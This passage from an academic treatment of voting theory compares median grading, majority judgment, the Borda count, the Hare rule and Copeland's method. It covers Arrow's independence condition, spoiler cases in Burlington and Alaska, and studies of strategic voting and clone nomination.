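A drawback of the narrower answer is that a winner whose authority comes only from a fair procedure cannot claim that the people have endorsed a particular programme. The answer also leaves open which procedure to adopt, because the Borda count, the Hare rule and Copeland's method all treat voters alike, and a town could adopt any of them before knowing who will stand.

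### Grades instead of rankings

Arrow's theorem assumes that voters only rank the candidates. Suppose instead that each voter gives every candidate one of five grades: excellent, good, acceptable, poor or terrible. A voter who grades A good and B acceptable ranks them in the same order as one who grades A good and B terrible, but the ballots differ. Grades can carry this information without measuring exactly how much better one candidate is than another.

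The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy restates Arrow's conditions for ballots on which voters grade the candidates. Independence then requires that if every voter gives x and y the same grades in two profiles, the group ranks x and y in the same order in both. *Median grading* ranks candidates by their median grade, which is the middle one when a candidate's grades are listed from highest to lowest. It meets all the restated conditions when the number of voters is odd and at least three.

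Every set of ballots gives each candidate a median grade, and the grades have a fixed order, so the result is always a consistent ranking. Each median depends only on that candidate's own grades, so the rule meets the restated independence condition.

To check unanimity, suppose every voter grades x above y, and y's median grade is good. More than half of the voters then grade y good or better. Those voters all grade x higher than y, so they grade x excellent, and x has the higher median. The same argument works for any other median.

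No voter is a dictator. Suppose one voter grades A good and B acceptable, while everyone else grades A acceptable and B good. B has the higher median, so B wins even though that voter graded A higher.

Median grading still breaks Arrow's original condition, which concerns only the order of the candidates on each ballot. In this example, two of the three voters prefer A to B throughout:

| Voter | A at first | B at first | A later | B later |
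|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | Acceptable | Excellent | Good |
| 2 | Good | Poor | Acceptable | Poor |
| 3 | Terrible | Excellent | Terrible | Excellent |
| Median | Good | Acceptable | Acceptable | Good |

A leads at first and B leads later, although no voter has changed how they rank A and B. The restated condition allows this because the grades have changed. B's later lead also goes against the majority, so someone who wants majority rule between two candidates has a reason to reject median grading.

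With only five grades, ties are common, and among six candidates at least two must have the same median. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed *majority judgment*, which ranks candidates by their medians, taking the lower middle grade when the number of grades is even. To break a tie, it removes one median grade from each tied candidate and compares the new medians, repeating this if necessary.

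Suppose five voters give A excellent, good, good, poor and terrible, and give B good, good, good, acceptable and poor. Both medians are good. Removing one grade of good from each list leaves a lower middle grade of poor for A and acceptable for B, so B ranks higher. The comparison uses no other candidate's grades.

Arrow came to take this approach seriously. In a 2012 interview quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he described voters sorting candidates into classes such as very good, good and bad. He said that this "changes the nature of voting" and acknowledged that his theorem did not include it.

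### When grades mean different things

Balinski and Laraki insist that voters need a common language of grades. The philosopher Michael Morreau showed in 2016 that if voters may instead have very different standards for awarding each grade, the grades contain no more information than rankings, and a close relative of Arrow's impossibility returns.

The example with three voters shows why. Voter 1 may have come to think better of both candidates, or may merely have become a more generous grader while voter 2 became stricter about what counts as good. Officials who cannot tell which happened have no basis for letting the new grades reverse the result. But if they ignore every change in grades that preserves the order on each ballot, they are using only rankings again.

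A common language could still develop in practice. Morreau's result is less of a problem for judges who use the same written standards than for millions of voters with no shared training. Teachers or wine tasters, for instance, may agree fairly closely on what deserves a given grade.

Voters may also change their standards when the list of candidates changes. Suppose 100 voters score candidates from 0 to 10, and the highest total wins:

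| Voters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| 45 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 550 | 945 | 225 |

B wins easily. If C withdraws, the first group, which prefers A to B, may give 10 to A and 0 to B. A then wins by 550 to 450. These voters may still be scoring honestly, using 10 for the best candidate on offer and 0 for the worst.

This violates the removal version of independence if we compare the ballots voters would cast with and without C. If officials only delete C from the old ballots, B still beats A by 945 to 550, so there is no violation. The restated independence condition also holds, because the first group changed B's score.

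Adding up scores can violate Arrow's original condition even if C stays in the race. If the first group lowers its score for B from 9 to 1, A beats B by 550 to 505, although no voter's ranking of the candidates has changed.

Median grading would elect A with or without C in this example, because a majority gives A the top score. But rescaling can change its result too. B leads in the later grades given by the three voters. Suppose voter 1 graded B good only by comparison with a dreadful third candidate. If that candidate leaves and voter 1 now grades B terrible, B's median falls to poor, and A wins because its median is still acceptable.

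Measuring preferences more precisely would not solve this problem. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that knowing the strength of each person's preferences does not avoid an impossibility result unless we can also compare those strengths between people. In the election with scores, we would need to know whether the first group's nine points for B mean the same as nine points from anyone else.

Maskin's warning about exaggeration in two-candidate races also applies to grades. He treats majority judgment as measuring strength of preference, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats its grades as purely ordered categories, but voters have an incentive to exaggerate on either view. In the three-voter example, voter 1 can make A win by grading B terrible, whatever voter 1 really thinks of B. With ranked ballots and majority rule, a voter who prefers A to B can do no better than rank A first.

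If every voter in a two-candidate race exaggerates fully, each gives one candidate the top grade and the other the bottom grade. With an odd number of voters, median grading and adding up scores then both elect the candidate the majority prefers. The ballots no longer contain the extra information that was supposed to make grades better than rankings.

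## How often third candidates change results

Any rule that gives up independence lets third candidates affect some results, but how much this matters depends partly on how often it happens. Researchers have asked whether voters could change the order of two candidates by moving only other candidates on their ballots, how far the ranking shifts when a candidate is removed, and whether removing a loser changes the winner. The answers differ greatly. Under the Hare rule, voters can always change the order of some pair by moving other candidates, but removing a loser would have changed the winner in fewer than 2 percent of the American elections studied.

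### Changing the order of a pair

In 2020 Keith Dougherty and Jac Heckelman estimated how often voting rules violate Arrow's conditions in elections with three candidates. Pandit and Cutrone extended their work to six candidates and used a more sensitive test for independence. They used 10,000 random profiles for each setting, as in their test of unanimity. For every pair of candidates in a profile, their program generated 500 more profiles in which the same number of voters preferred each of the two as in the original. If the voting rule ordered the pair differently in any of these, or turned a lead into a tie, they counted the original profile as a violation.

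They generated the ballots in two ways. Under *impartial culture*, each voter picks a ranking at random. Under *impartial anonymous culture*, every possible set of totals for the rankings is equally likely, so lopsided electorates come up much more often. With three candidates and 10,000 voters, these percentages of profiles violated independence:

| Rule | Impartial culture | Impartial anonymous culture |
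|---|---|---|
| Hare | 100 | 100 |
| Copeland | 100 | 99.98 |
| Borda | 100 | 84.12 |
| Ranked Pairs | 100 | 75.87 |

The paper's figures for Copeland's method are inconsistent. With three candidates and 100 voters under impartial anonymous culture, one table shows independence violations in 100 percent of profiles, but another shows violations of at least one of Arrow's conditions in only 85.50 percent. The second figure should not be lower than the first, because independence is one of those conditions. The full results in the appendix give 99.98 percent. The 85.50 figure is probably a copying error, since it matches the one for Coombs, a different rule.

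Pandit and Cutrone's rate of independence violations for Copeland's method under impartial anonymous culture is about 20 percentage points higher than Dougherty and Heckelman's earlier figure. Dougherty and Heckelman held that the method cannot violate independence when a majority of voters submit identical ballots. Pandit and Cutrone give a counterexample in which two voters rank the candidates A, B, C and a third ranks them B, C, A, so Copeland's method puts A above B. If one of the first two voters switches to C, A, B, the ballots form a majority cycle and all three candidates tie, although nobody has changed their order of A and B.

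We can explain most of these rates without a simulation. Suppose some voters prefer x to y and others prefer y to x. Under the Hare rule, if everyone who prefers x ranks z first, x gets no first-choice votes and finishes last. If everyone who prefers y ranks z first instead, y finishes last. The result can therefore place x and y in either order, even though no voter has changed their preference between the two.

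Under Copeland's method with three candidates, voters can turn almost any lead between x and y into a tie by creating a cycle. They can reverse the order only if x and y tie head-to-head. Copeland's rate is therefore almost as high as Hare's, even though its changes are milder.

The Borda count resists such changes when majorities are large. With three candidates, it can overrule a majority of almost two-thirds, but not a larger one. A profile therefore passes the test only if all three pairwise majorities exceed two-thirds.

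Under impartial culture, a large electorate splits almost evenly on every pair, so almost no profile passes. Under impartial anonymous culture, integrating over all possible vote shares shows that 10/81 of profiles pass in a very large electorate, so the true violation rate is about 87.7 percent. The simulation found 84.12 percent because 500 random profiles sometimes do not include one that changes the order, a limitation that Pandit and Cutrone acknowledge.

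With four candidates, the majority preferring one candidate to another must exceed three-quarters to guarantee that the other candidates can't reverse the pair's order under the Borda count. An election is safe from such reversals only if all six pairs meet this threshold. In simulations, the share of elections in which other candidates can reverse a pair's order under the Borda count rises to 99.90 percent.

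### Why high violation rates do not make winners arbitrary

Suppose 6,500 voters rank the candidates A, B, C and 3,500 rank them B, A, C. The Borda count, the Hare rule and Copeland's method all rank the candidates A, B, C, and removing C does not change the order of A and B. Yet this profile counts as a violation for all three rules. Under the Borda count, for instance, if the 3,500 voters moved C to second place, B would finish ahead of A, because B would gain 7,000 points on A from their ballots and lose only 6,500 on the others.

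A violation shows only that other ballots could have produced a different order, even if no voter was likely to cast them. A profile counts as a violation if just one pair of candidates can change order, even if those two are competing for last place. Six candidates form 15 pairs, so almost every profile has at least one that can change.

In simulations with 10,000 voters under impartial anonymous culture, pairwise majority failed to produce a consistent ranking in 6.34 percent of profiles with three candidates and 24.13 percent with four. Under impartial culture, the rates were 9.19 and 27.36 percent. Pandit and Cutrone conclude that pairwise majority is the rule least likely to violate Arrow's conditions.

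However, this comparison favours pairwise majority, which fails only if the ballots in the original profile produce an inconsistent ranking. The other rules fail if any other possible profile would change the order of a pair. Pairwise majority would almost always fail too if it were enough that voters could create a cycle without changing their order of one pair. The cycles that produce ties under Copeland's method would leave pairwise majority without a ranking.

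The rates also depend on how the simulation generates ballots. In *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025) call simulations that draw ballots from uniform distributions highly unrealistic. They use real ballots and measure how much a ranking changes, rather than only whether it could change.

### How far the ranking shifts

Sana and colleagues remove each candidate in turn, recount the ballots and compare the new ranking with the original order of the remaining candidates. They count *swaps*, the pairs whose order has changed. With m candidates, removing one leaves (m−1)(m−2)/2 pairs, so the index is

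1 − total swaps / [m × (m−1)(m−2)/2].

A score of 1 means no removal changes the order of the remaining candidates, and 0 means every removal completely reverses it. The index measures the removal version of independence, although Sana and colleagues present it as a measure of Arrow's condition.

Five candidates stood in Renfrewshire Ward 2, Scotland, in the 2022 local election. The Borda count scored 0.93 (two swaps, out of a maximum of 30 with five candidates), plurality rule 0.80 (six swaps) and the single transferable vote 0.73 (eight swaps). Cathy McEwan, the Condorcet winner, came first under all three rules, which differed only in the order of the other candidates.

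Sana and colleagues did not test Copeland's method, but we can work out its score in this ward. They report that the Borda ranking agrees with every pairwise majority. Unless some pair tied exactly, Copeland's method would produce the same ranking and keep the remaining candidates in the same order whoever dropped out, so it would score 1.

The earlier election with 100 voters allows a direct comparison between the three rules. The table shows the number of swaps when each of the four candidates is removed:

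| Rule | A removed | B removed | C removed | D removed | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Hare | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.58 |
| Copeland | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The index counts swaps at the top and bottom of the ranking equally, so it does not show how often the winner changes. Under the Borda count, the only swap occurs when B, the winner, is removed and A moves above C. Under the Hare rule, two of the removals change the winner.

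Sana and colleagues calculated the index for 1,070 Scottish local elections. The Borda count most often scored highest among the five rules they tested. It also did best on a second index, which measures agreement with pairwise majorities. In Renfrewshire, the Borda count scored a perfect 1 on that index, while the transferable vote scored 0.44 because it ranked one pair of candidates in an order that only about three in ten voters supported.

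These results are limited evidence about the Hare rule because the elections filled several seats at once, usually three or four. The single transferable vote works like the Hare rule when there is one seat, but with more seats it elects candidates who reach a quota and transfers their surplus votes. Voters also often rank only as many candidates as there are seats, and Sana and colleagues had to turn a set of winners into a full ranking.

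They also question whether a high score is always desirable in politics. A stable ranking may respond less to changes in opinion, and one that follows majorities may give large minorities too little representation.

### Burlington, 2009

In March 2009 Burlington, Vermont, used the Hare rule to elect its mayor. The three strongest candidates were Kurt Wright, a Republican; Bob Kiss, the Progressive incumbent; and Andy Montroll, Democrat. Electowiki's *2009 Burlington mayoral election* gives the official count:

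| Round | Wright | Kiss | Montroll | Others | Inactive ballots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,951 | 2,585 | 2,063 | 1,377 | 4 |
| 2 | 3,294 | 2,981 | 2,554 | – | 151 |
| 3 | 4,061 | 4,313 | – | – | 606 |

Montroll was eliminated after the second round, and Kiss beat Wright by 252 votes. On the ballots, however, voters preferred Montroll to Kiss by 4,064 to 3,476. A table of ballots in Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, also puts Montroll ahead of Wright by 4,597 to 3,668. Montroll was the Condorcet winner, but he was eliminated because rivals on both sides drew first-choice votes away from him, which can happen to centrists under the Hare rule.

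If Wright, the runner-up, had not stood and the ballots had otherwise stayed the same, Montroll would have won. Of the voters who ranked Wright first among the final three, 1,513 ranked Montroll second and 495 ranked Kiss second, but these second choices were never counted.

Kiss could also have lost by gaining support. Suppose 450 voters who listed only Wright, and 300 who ranked Wright first and Kiss second, had moved Kiss to first place. Wright would have fallen to 2,544 votes in the second round, ten fewer than Montroll, and been eliminated. Montroll would then have beaten Kiss by 4,064 to 3,926.

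Copeland's method would have elected Montroll from these ballots, and so would the Borda count, at least among the final three. If each ballot gives two points to its first choice among them, one to its second and none to anyone it leaves out, Montroll gets 8,664 points, Kiss 7,791 and Wright 7,732. Under either rule, removing any one of the three would leave the other two in the same order.

Bristow-Johnson (2023), in *The failure of Instant Runoff to accomplish the purpose*, argues that the Hare rule failed in Burlington to deliver what its promoters had promised, including a majority winner and an end to spoilers. In 2010 the city's voters repealed the rule by 52 to 48 percent and went back to holding a separate runoff when no candidate for mayor received more than 40 percent. In March 2021 they voted by 64 to 36 percent to bring the rule back for city council elections, but not yet for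 mayoral elections.

### Alaska, August 2022

Alaska first used the Hare rule in August 2022, in a special election for its seat in the US House of Representatives. The candidates were Mary Peltola, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Sarah Palin and Nick Begich. RCVis' *Alaska House of Representatives Special Election* and its page on the later rounds reproduce the official count:

| Round | Peltola | Palin | Begich | Write-ins |
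|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74,817 | 58,339 | 52,536 | 2,974 |
| 2 | 75,799 | 58,973 | 53,810 | – |
| 3 | 91,266 | 86,026 | – | – |

When Begich was eliminated, 27,053 of his ballots went to Palin and 15,467 to Peltola. The other 11,290 did not count for either. According to Ballotpedia's *United States House of Representatives special election in Alaska, 2022*, 47 of these gave several candidates the same rank, and the rest had no usable choices left.

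The state also published an anonymous record of the ballots. From this, Graham-Squire and McCune (2022), in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*, worked out the pairwise contests:

| Contest | Winner's votes | Loser's votes |
|---|---|---|
| Begich against Peltola | 87,859 | 79,451 |
| Begich against Palin | 101,217 | 63,618 |
| Peltola against Palin | 91,266 | 86,026 |

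Begich was the Condorcet winner, and Palin lost both of her head-to-head contests. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* (2026) also uses the ballot records and confirms that majorities preferred Begich to each rival. If Palin had not stood, Begich would have beaten Peltola by 8,408 votes on the same ballots. Copeland's method would have elected Begich even with Palin in the race. The Borda count would have too, with 189,076 points for Begich, 170,717 for Peltola and 149,644 for Palin.

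Peltola's victory depended on Palin finishing ahead of Begich. If 6,000 voters who listed only Palin had put Peltola first and Palin second, Palin would have fallen behind Begich and been eliminated. Begich would then have beaten Peltola by 87,859 to 85,451, so the extra votes would have made Peltola lose the seat.

Some of Palin's supporters would also have done better by not voting. If 6,000 voters who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola last had stayed home, Palin would again have dropped out first, and Begich would have beaten Peltola by 81,859 votes to 79,451.

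The same three candidates stood again in November, along with a fourth who received less than 2 percent. This time Peltola was the Condorcet winner, according to *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election* (2023). About 85 percent of the Begich ballots that transferred to another candidate went to Palin, up from about 64 percent in August. The share of Peltola's supporters who ranked Begich above Palin fell from 62 to 42 percent. Removing any one losing candidate would not have changed the result, because Peltola beat every rival head-to-head.

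Alaskans have since voted twice on whether to repeal the system, which also includes an open primary that sends four candidates to the general election. Repeal failed in 2024 by 743 votes after a recount, 160,973 to 160,230 (Percival, 2026, *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election*). It failed again in November 2026, by 54 to 46 percent (Huang, 2026, *Results in Alaska’s 2026 ranked choice voting elections*, FairVote).

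In the same election, Peltola won a US Senate seat with just over 50 percent of first choices, and Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins won the governorship with 51 percent. Both would still have had a majority if any loser were removed from the ballots, so neither race had a spoiler in this sense under the Hare rule. Begich, who had won the House seat in 2024, kept it with 51.35 percent in the final round.

### Spoilers and cycles in real ballots

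Graham-Squire and McCune's 2023 survey covers 182 American elections between 2004 and 2022 in which no candidate had a majority of first choices. They counted how often the Hare rule produced various problems:

| Problem | Elections | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A losing candidate or group of them is a spoiler | 3 | 1.6% |
| The Condorcet winner loses | 2 | 1.1% |
| The winner could lose by rising on some ballots | 3 | 1.6% |
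| A loser could win by falling on some ballots | 2 | 1.1% |
| Some voters would do better by staying at home | 1 | 0.5% |

The rate for Condorcet winners is based on 181 elections, because one election had no Condorcet winner. These rates may be slightly too low, because the program could not test every group of possible spoilers in elections with many candidates, and no known test finds every failure of monotonicity when voters leave candidates off their ballots. But the rates would be lower if the survey included elections with a first-round majority, in which the Hare rule cannot have any of these problems. Graham-Squire and McCune say there were easily at least 100 such elections.

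Some of the failures depend on very specific changes to the ballots. In a 2020 race for San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, Myrna Melgar beat Joel Engardio in the final round after Vilaska Nguyen was eliminated. Graham-Squire and McCune found that Engardio would have won if 800 voters had moved him from first place to second, below Nguyen. Their figures for the final three candidates show that Melgar would not have been eliminated before Nguyen with fewer than 798 such voters, and that Engardio could not have beaten Nguyen outright with more than 802.

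The election without a Condorcet winner was a 2021 city council race in Ward 2 of Minneapolis. Among the final three candidates, Yusra Arab had 3,236 first choices, Robin Wonsley Worlobah 2,879 and Cam Gordon 2,800. Gordon dropped out, and Worlobah beat Arab by 4,056 to 4,037. Graham-Squire and McCune's table of ballots gives the other two contests:

- Arab beats Gordon by 4,324 to 4,099.
- Gordon beats Worlobah by 3,708 to 3,635.

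Arab was therefore a spoiler, because Gordon would have beaten Worlobah without her. Other rules would also have produced a spoiler on the same ballots. The Borda count elects Arab with 8,361 points, ahead of Gordon with 7,807 and Worlobah with 7,691. Gordon is the spoiler in that case, because Worlobah would beat Arab without him. Copeland's method gives a three-way tie, and there is a spoiler whichever candidate wins the tiebreak.

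One election in 182 is about 0.5 percent, far below the 6 percent rate of cycles in simulations with three candidates. The low rate supports Mackie's view that majority cycles are rare in large electorates, although the survey covered only cycles that leave no Condorcet winner.

Copeland's method can have a spoiler only when there is no Condorcet winner, so on these ballots it could have had one in at most one of the 182 elections. The Hare rule had spoilers in three. Graham-Squire and McCune did not calculate a spoiler rate for the Borda count. It would have elected the Condorcet winner from among the final three candidates in both Burlington and Alaska, but two elections are too few for a general comparison. Voters might also have ranked the candidates differently under another rule.

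Multi-seat elections offer a larger sample. In *The Spoiler Effect in Multiwinner Ranked-Choice Elections*, Brubach and McCune (2024) examined 999 Scottish local elections. They found spoilers in 49 (4.9 percent) under Scotland's version of the single transferable vote and in 24 (2.4 percent) under another version, called Meek. Here a spoiler is a loser whose removal changes any of the winners, so these rates are not directly comparable with the American figure. In an earlier study of 1,079 Scottish elections, McCune and Graham-Squire found 21 in which a winner could lose by gaining support.

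Some elections may carry a higher risk than the low overall rates suggest. The elections in Burlington, Alaska and Minneapolis each had three candidates with substantial support and a close contest to avoid elimination. A city with three strong parties might therefore have more spoilers than the American average. Graham-Squire and McCune add that even one failure could matter a great deal in an important election, and point out that Maine uses the Hare rule to allocate its electoral votes for president.

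## Strategic voting and strategic candidacy

If third candidates can change a result, voters have a reason to rank them dishonestly, and parties have a reason to nominate extra candidates. This gives some support to the political scientist Iain McLean's claim that a voting rule without independence is open to gross manipulation. However, every ranked rule that a democracy could accept allows some manipulation, and the Borda count, the Hare rule and Copeland's method differ widely in how much they allow.

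### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that in at least one profile a voter can get a better result by submitting a false ranking. This holds for every ranked rule that accepts all rankings, always picks a single winner and can elect at least three different candidates, unless the rule has a dictator, a voter who always gets their favourite among the possible winners.

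Satterthwaite called his paper *Strategy-proofness and Arrow's conditions*, and a short argument shows how strategy-proofness is connected to independence. Suppose no voter can gain by lying, and one voter's switch to a new ballot changes the winner from x to y. The old ballot must rank x above y, because otherwise a voter who honestly held that ranking would gain by submitting the new one. For the same reason, the new ballot must rank y above x. The voter can therefore change the winner from x to y only by reversing their order of x and y, not by changing only where they rank a third candidate z.

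This is a form of independence, applied to winners and to one ballot at a time. Conversely, if a voter who changes their ballot can switch the winner from x to y only when the old ballot ranks x above y and the new one ranks y above x, then any lie that changes the winner leaves the liar worse off.

McLean is therefore right that violating independence makes manipulation possible. But the only rules that prevent manipulation have a dictator or fewer than three possible winners. Pairwise majority, which satisfies independence, is exempt from the theorem only because it sometimes produces no winner. If w is the Condorcet winner, the voters who prefer y to w are a minority, so they cannot make y beat w. They may still be able to create a cycle by making w lose to another candidate. Whether they gain then depends on how the group breaks the cycle, which pairwise majority does not specify.

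### How voters can exploit each rule

**Borda.** In an earlier example, one voter ranks the candidates A, B, C, D and two rank them B, A, C, D. On Maskin's scale of 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, the first voter can turn an 11–10 win for B into a 10–9 win for A by submitting A, C, D, B. Voting theorists use the term *burying* for ranking a strong rival below candidates the voter likes less.

Burying can backfire if both sides try it. Suppose two voters honestly rank the candidates A, B, C, D and two rank them B, A, C, D, so that A and B tie with 14 points each. If the first pair submits A, C, D, B and the second B, C, D, A, then A and B fall to 10 points and C wins with 12, although all four voters prefer both A and B to C.

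Burying achieves nothing under the Hare rule, because a ballot's lower choices have no effect until the higher ones have been eliminated. Voters can gain by *compromising*, which means ranking an acceptable candidate above their favourite. In the election with 100 voters, one of the 21 voters who rank the candidates C, B, A, D can make B, their second choice, win instead of A, their third, by putting B first.

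Because the Hare rule is not monotonic, voters can sometimes also help a favourite by ranking it lower. In the earlier example with 17 voters, A loses with eight first choices but wins if two of its eight supporters put B first. Exactly two must switch, because one or three would create a tie for last place and four would eliminate A.

Copeland's method rewards burying, because voters can bury a Condorcet winner to create a cycle. In the election with 100 voters, C is the Condorcet winner and beats A by 53 to 47. If four of the 27 voters who rank the candidates D, B, C, A swap their last two, A beats C by 51 to 49, and A, B and C have two wins each. A tie-break by total votes elects B, whom these four voters prefer to C. A different tie-break might elect A, their last choice.

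With five candidates, burying can produce an outright win under Copeland's rule. Suppose C beats everyone, B beats everyone except C, and the other three form a cycle in which A beats D, D beats E and E beats A. If B's supporters reverse C's wins over D and E by ranking both above C, C drops from four wins to two. D and E rise to two each, A still has one, and B wins with three.

### How often manipulation is possible

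Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015), in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, tested 54 rules on simulated elections with three candidates. Their largest source was a series of 610 German surveys from 1977 to 2008, in which people rated politicians. Every set of three politicians in a survey became an election, which gave 126,637 in all. For each one, they checked whether the voters who preferred some losing candidate could have elected that candidate by changing their ballots in any way, while everyone else voted honestly. They also treated the ratings as utilities and checked how often honest voting elected the candidate with the highest total:

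| Rule | No group can manipulate | Highest total utility wins |
|---|---|---|
| Hare | 98.0% | 94.5% |
| Condorcet winner, otherwise Hare | 98.0% | 95.2% |
| Minimax | 84.6% | 95.2% |
| Plurality | 77.5% | 90.3% |
| Condorcet winner, otherwise Borda | 76.9% | 95.2% |
| Borda | 62.3% | 95.4% |

Copeland's method is not among the 54 rules, but two of the rows show how much its tie-break matters. With three candidates and no tied contests, it elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise declares a three-way tie. Groups can manipulate the result in 2 percent of these elections if the Hare rule breaks the tie, and in 23 percent if Borda scores break it.

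American survey data gave very similar results for resistance to manipulation. In *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, Green-Armytage (2013) had already compared eight rules and found that the Hare rule was the least vulnerable to strategic voting and the Borda count among the most.

These results count against McLean's claim. In Pandit and Cutrone's simulations of three-candidate elections under the Hare rule, every profile had some pair of candidates whose order could be changed by moving the third candidate on voters' ballots. Under the Borda count, this was true of only 84 percent of profiles in one of their models. Yet the Hare rule is much harder to manipulate, because a violation of independence helps a manipulator only if the voters who could change the result would also prefer the new one.

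Modifying the Hare rule to elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one does not make it easier to manipulate. Green-Armytage and colleagues prove this for almost every familiar rule. To see why it holds for the Hare rule, leave ties aside and suppose that w wins an election under that rule and no group can manipulate the result. Then w must be the Condorcet winner, because a majority that preferred another candidate could have elected that candidate by ranking them first. So w also wins under the modified rule. Now suppose a group that prefers y to w tries to elect y. Most voters prefer w to y and still vote honestly, so y cannot become the Condorcet winner. The group could then elect y only if y won under the original Hare rule, which we assumed it could not bring about.

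All these figures count opportunities to manipulate. To use one, a group needs to know how others will vote and to coordinate its own members, and it may end up worse off for trying. *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* (Berker, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Australian parties that lost support after telling their voters how to rank candidates tactically.

### More candidates

*Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) covers Copeland's method and elections with more than three candidates. In its model, each voter has a probability θ of holding one particular ranking, and otherwise picks a ranking at random. In a very large electorate, each rule has a threshold value of θ below which some group of voters can almost certainly manipulate the result, and above which almost certainly no group can.

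The threshold is zero for the Hare rule, so even a slight tendency to agree is enough. Durand (2025) explains in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* that the favourite's share of first choices among any k remaining candidates is θ + (1 − θ)/k, which is more than 1/k. These voters prefer the favourite, so none of them would join a group working for a remaining rival. The favourite therefore cannot finish last in any round while that rival survives.

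For Copeland's method with five or more candidates, the threshold for θ is one quarter. A group working for one rival will try to make the favourite lose to other candidates. The group fails if more than half of the voters rank the favourite above both the rival and any third candidate. That share is θ + (1 − θ)/3, which exceeds one half when θ is above one quarter.

The Borda threshold rises with the number of candidates, m. The most promising rival is second in the shared ranking. Half of the random voters prefer this rival, and by burying the favourite they each give the rival a lead of m − 1 points. The other half give the favourite an average lead of (m + 1)/3, and everyone with the shared ranking gives it a lead of one. The rival overtakes the favourite when

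(1 − θ)/2 × [(m − 1) − (m + 1)/3] > θ,

which simplifies to θ < (m − 2)/(m + 1). The threshold is one half with five candidates and about 0.73 with ten.

Durand then tested the rules on ballots from 162 American elections and on 2,243 sets of film ratings by Netflix users, filling gaps and breaking ties at random. With five or more candidates, the Hare rule was the hardest to manipulate, followed by Copeland's method and then the Borda count, as in the model. In the Netflix data, groups could manipulate the Hare rule in fewer than 12 percent of cases, however many candidates there were.

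### The power of a single lie

Berker and colleagues propose measuring how many extra honest copies of a ballot would be certain to help a voter at least as much as the most effective lie. The Borda count does best on this measure. With m candidates, it never requires more than m − 2 copies. An honest ballot already gives a candidate x a lead of at least one point over any candidate the voter likes less, and a lie can raise that lead to at most m − 1. Each extra honest ballot adds at least one point to the lead, so m − 2 of them have at least the same effect as the lie.

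An example of theirs, with 41 voters, shows the contrast with the Hare rule:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D |
| 1 | D, A, B, C |
| 10 | B, C, D, A |
| 10 | C, D, A, B |
| 19 | D, C, B, A |

D wins under both rules, but the voter in the first row can make C win under both by submitting C, A, B, D. Under the Borda count, this changes a 90–89 win for D into a 91–90 win for C. Adding two copies of the voter's honest ballot would also elect C. Under the Hare rule, D still wins after eight copies are added. The voter needs 40 added copies, enough to form a majority, to guarantee a better result however ties are broken.

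With n voters, one dishonest ballot under the Hare rule can be worth as much as n − 1 honest ones. For rules that treat candidates alike and use only the winner of each pairwise contest, including Copeland's method, this maximum is at least n − 2. With 1,000 voters and five candidates, the maximum is 999 under the Hare rule, at least 998 under Copeland's method and only 3 under the Borda count. Berker and colleagues also prove that, with m candidates, no rule that treats voters alike and under which any candidate can win can guarantee a maximum below m − 2 for electorates of every size.

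The results for groups and for single voters are compatible. Under the Hare rule, a lie has a large effect when it changes a very close elimination, but such chances are rare. Under the Borda count, each lie moves only a few points, but the points add up across a large group. Saari likewise finds in *Susceptibility to manipulation* that, with three candidates, the Borda count is the scoring rule least open to manipulation by small groups. One ballot hardly ever decides a public election, so the evidence about large groups matters more there.

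### Adding clones

Parties can also try to change a result by choosing who stands. In 1987 Tideman proposed independence of clones as a safeguard. Clones are candidates whom every voter ranks next to one another, and under this criterion adding or removing one of a set of clones must not affect whether anyone outside the set wins. This is much weaker than the removal version of independence because it applies only to clones.

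The Borda count fails even this test. Suppose 60 voters prefer A to B and 40 prefer B to A, so A wins. B's party then nominates B′, whom every voter ranks just below B:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 60 | A, B, B′ |
| 40 | B, B′, A |

B now wins by 140 points to 120. The extra candidate adds a point to B's score on every ballot, but to A's score only on the 60 that rank A first. If 90 percent of voters preferred A, eight such clones would tie the two candidates at 810 points each per 100 voters, and a ninth would elect B.

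A's party can respond by nominating A′, whom every voter ranks just below A. A would then beat B by 220 to 180. The outcome then depends partly on how many candidates each party can find.

Copeland's method fails in a different way. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so that all three tie. Now replace B with three clones who beat one another in a circle, as on these ballots:

| Voter | Ranking |
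|---|---|
| 1 | A, B1, B2, B3, C |
| 2 | B2, B3, B1, C, A |
| 3 | C, A, B3, B1, B2 |

A beats all three clones and wins alone with three points. Each clone has two points, for beating C and one other clone, and C has one. Only A's side gains from the clones, so it has the motive to recruit them. Cloning cannot make a Condorcet winner lose to an outsider. If an outsider is cloned, the Condorcet winner beats every copy and still wins. If the Condorcet winner is cloned, each copy beats every outsider, so one of the copies wins.

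The Hare rule passes the test, apart from ties. When one clone is eliminated, its ballots move to another clone, because no ballot ranks an outsider between clones. The last remaining clone therefore has exactly the votes that the original candidate would have had. An outsider eliminated while several clones remain has fewer votes than any one of them, and so fewer than the original candidate would have had. The outsiders are therefore eliminated in the same order with or without the clones.

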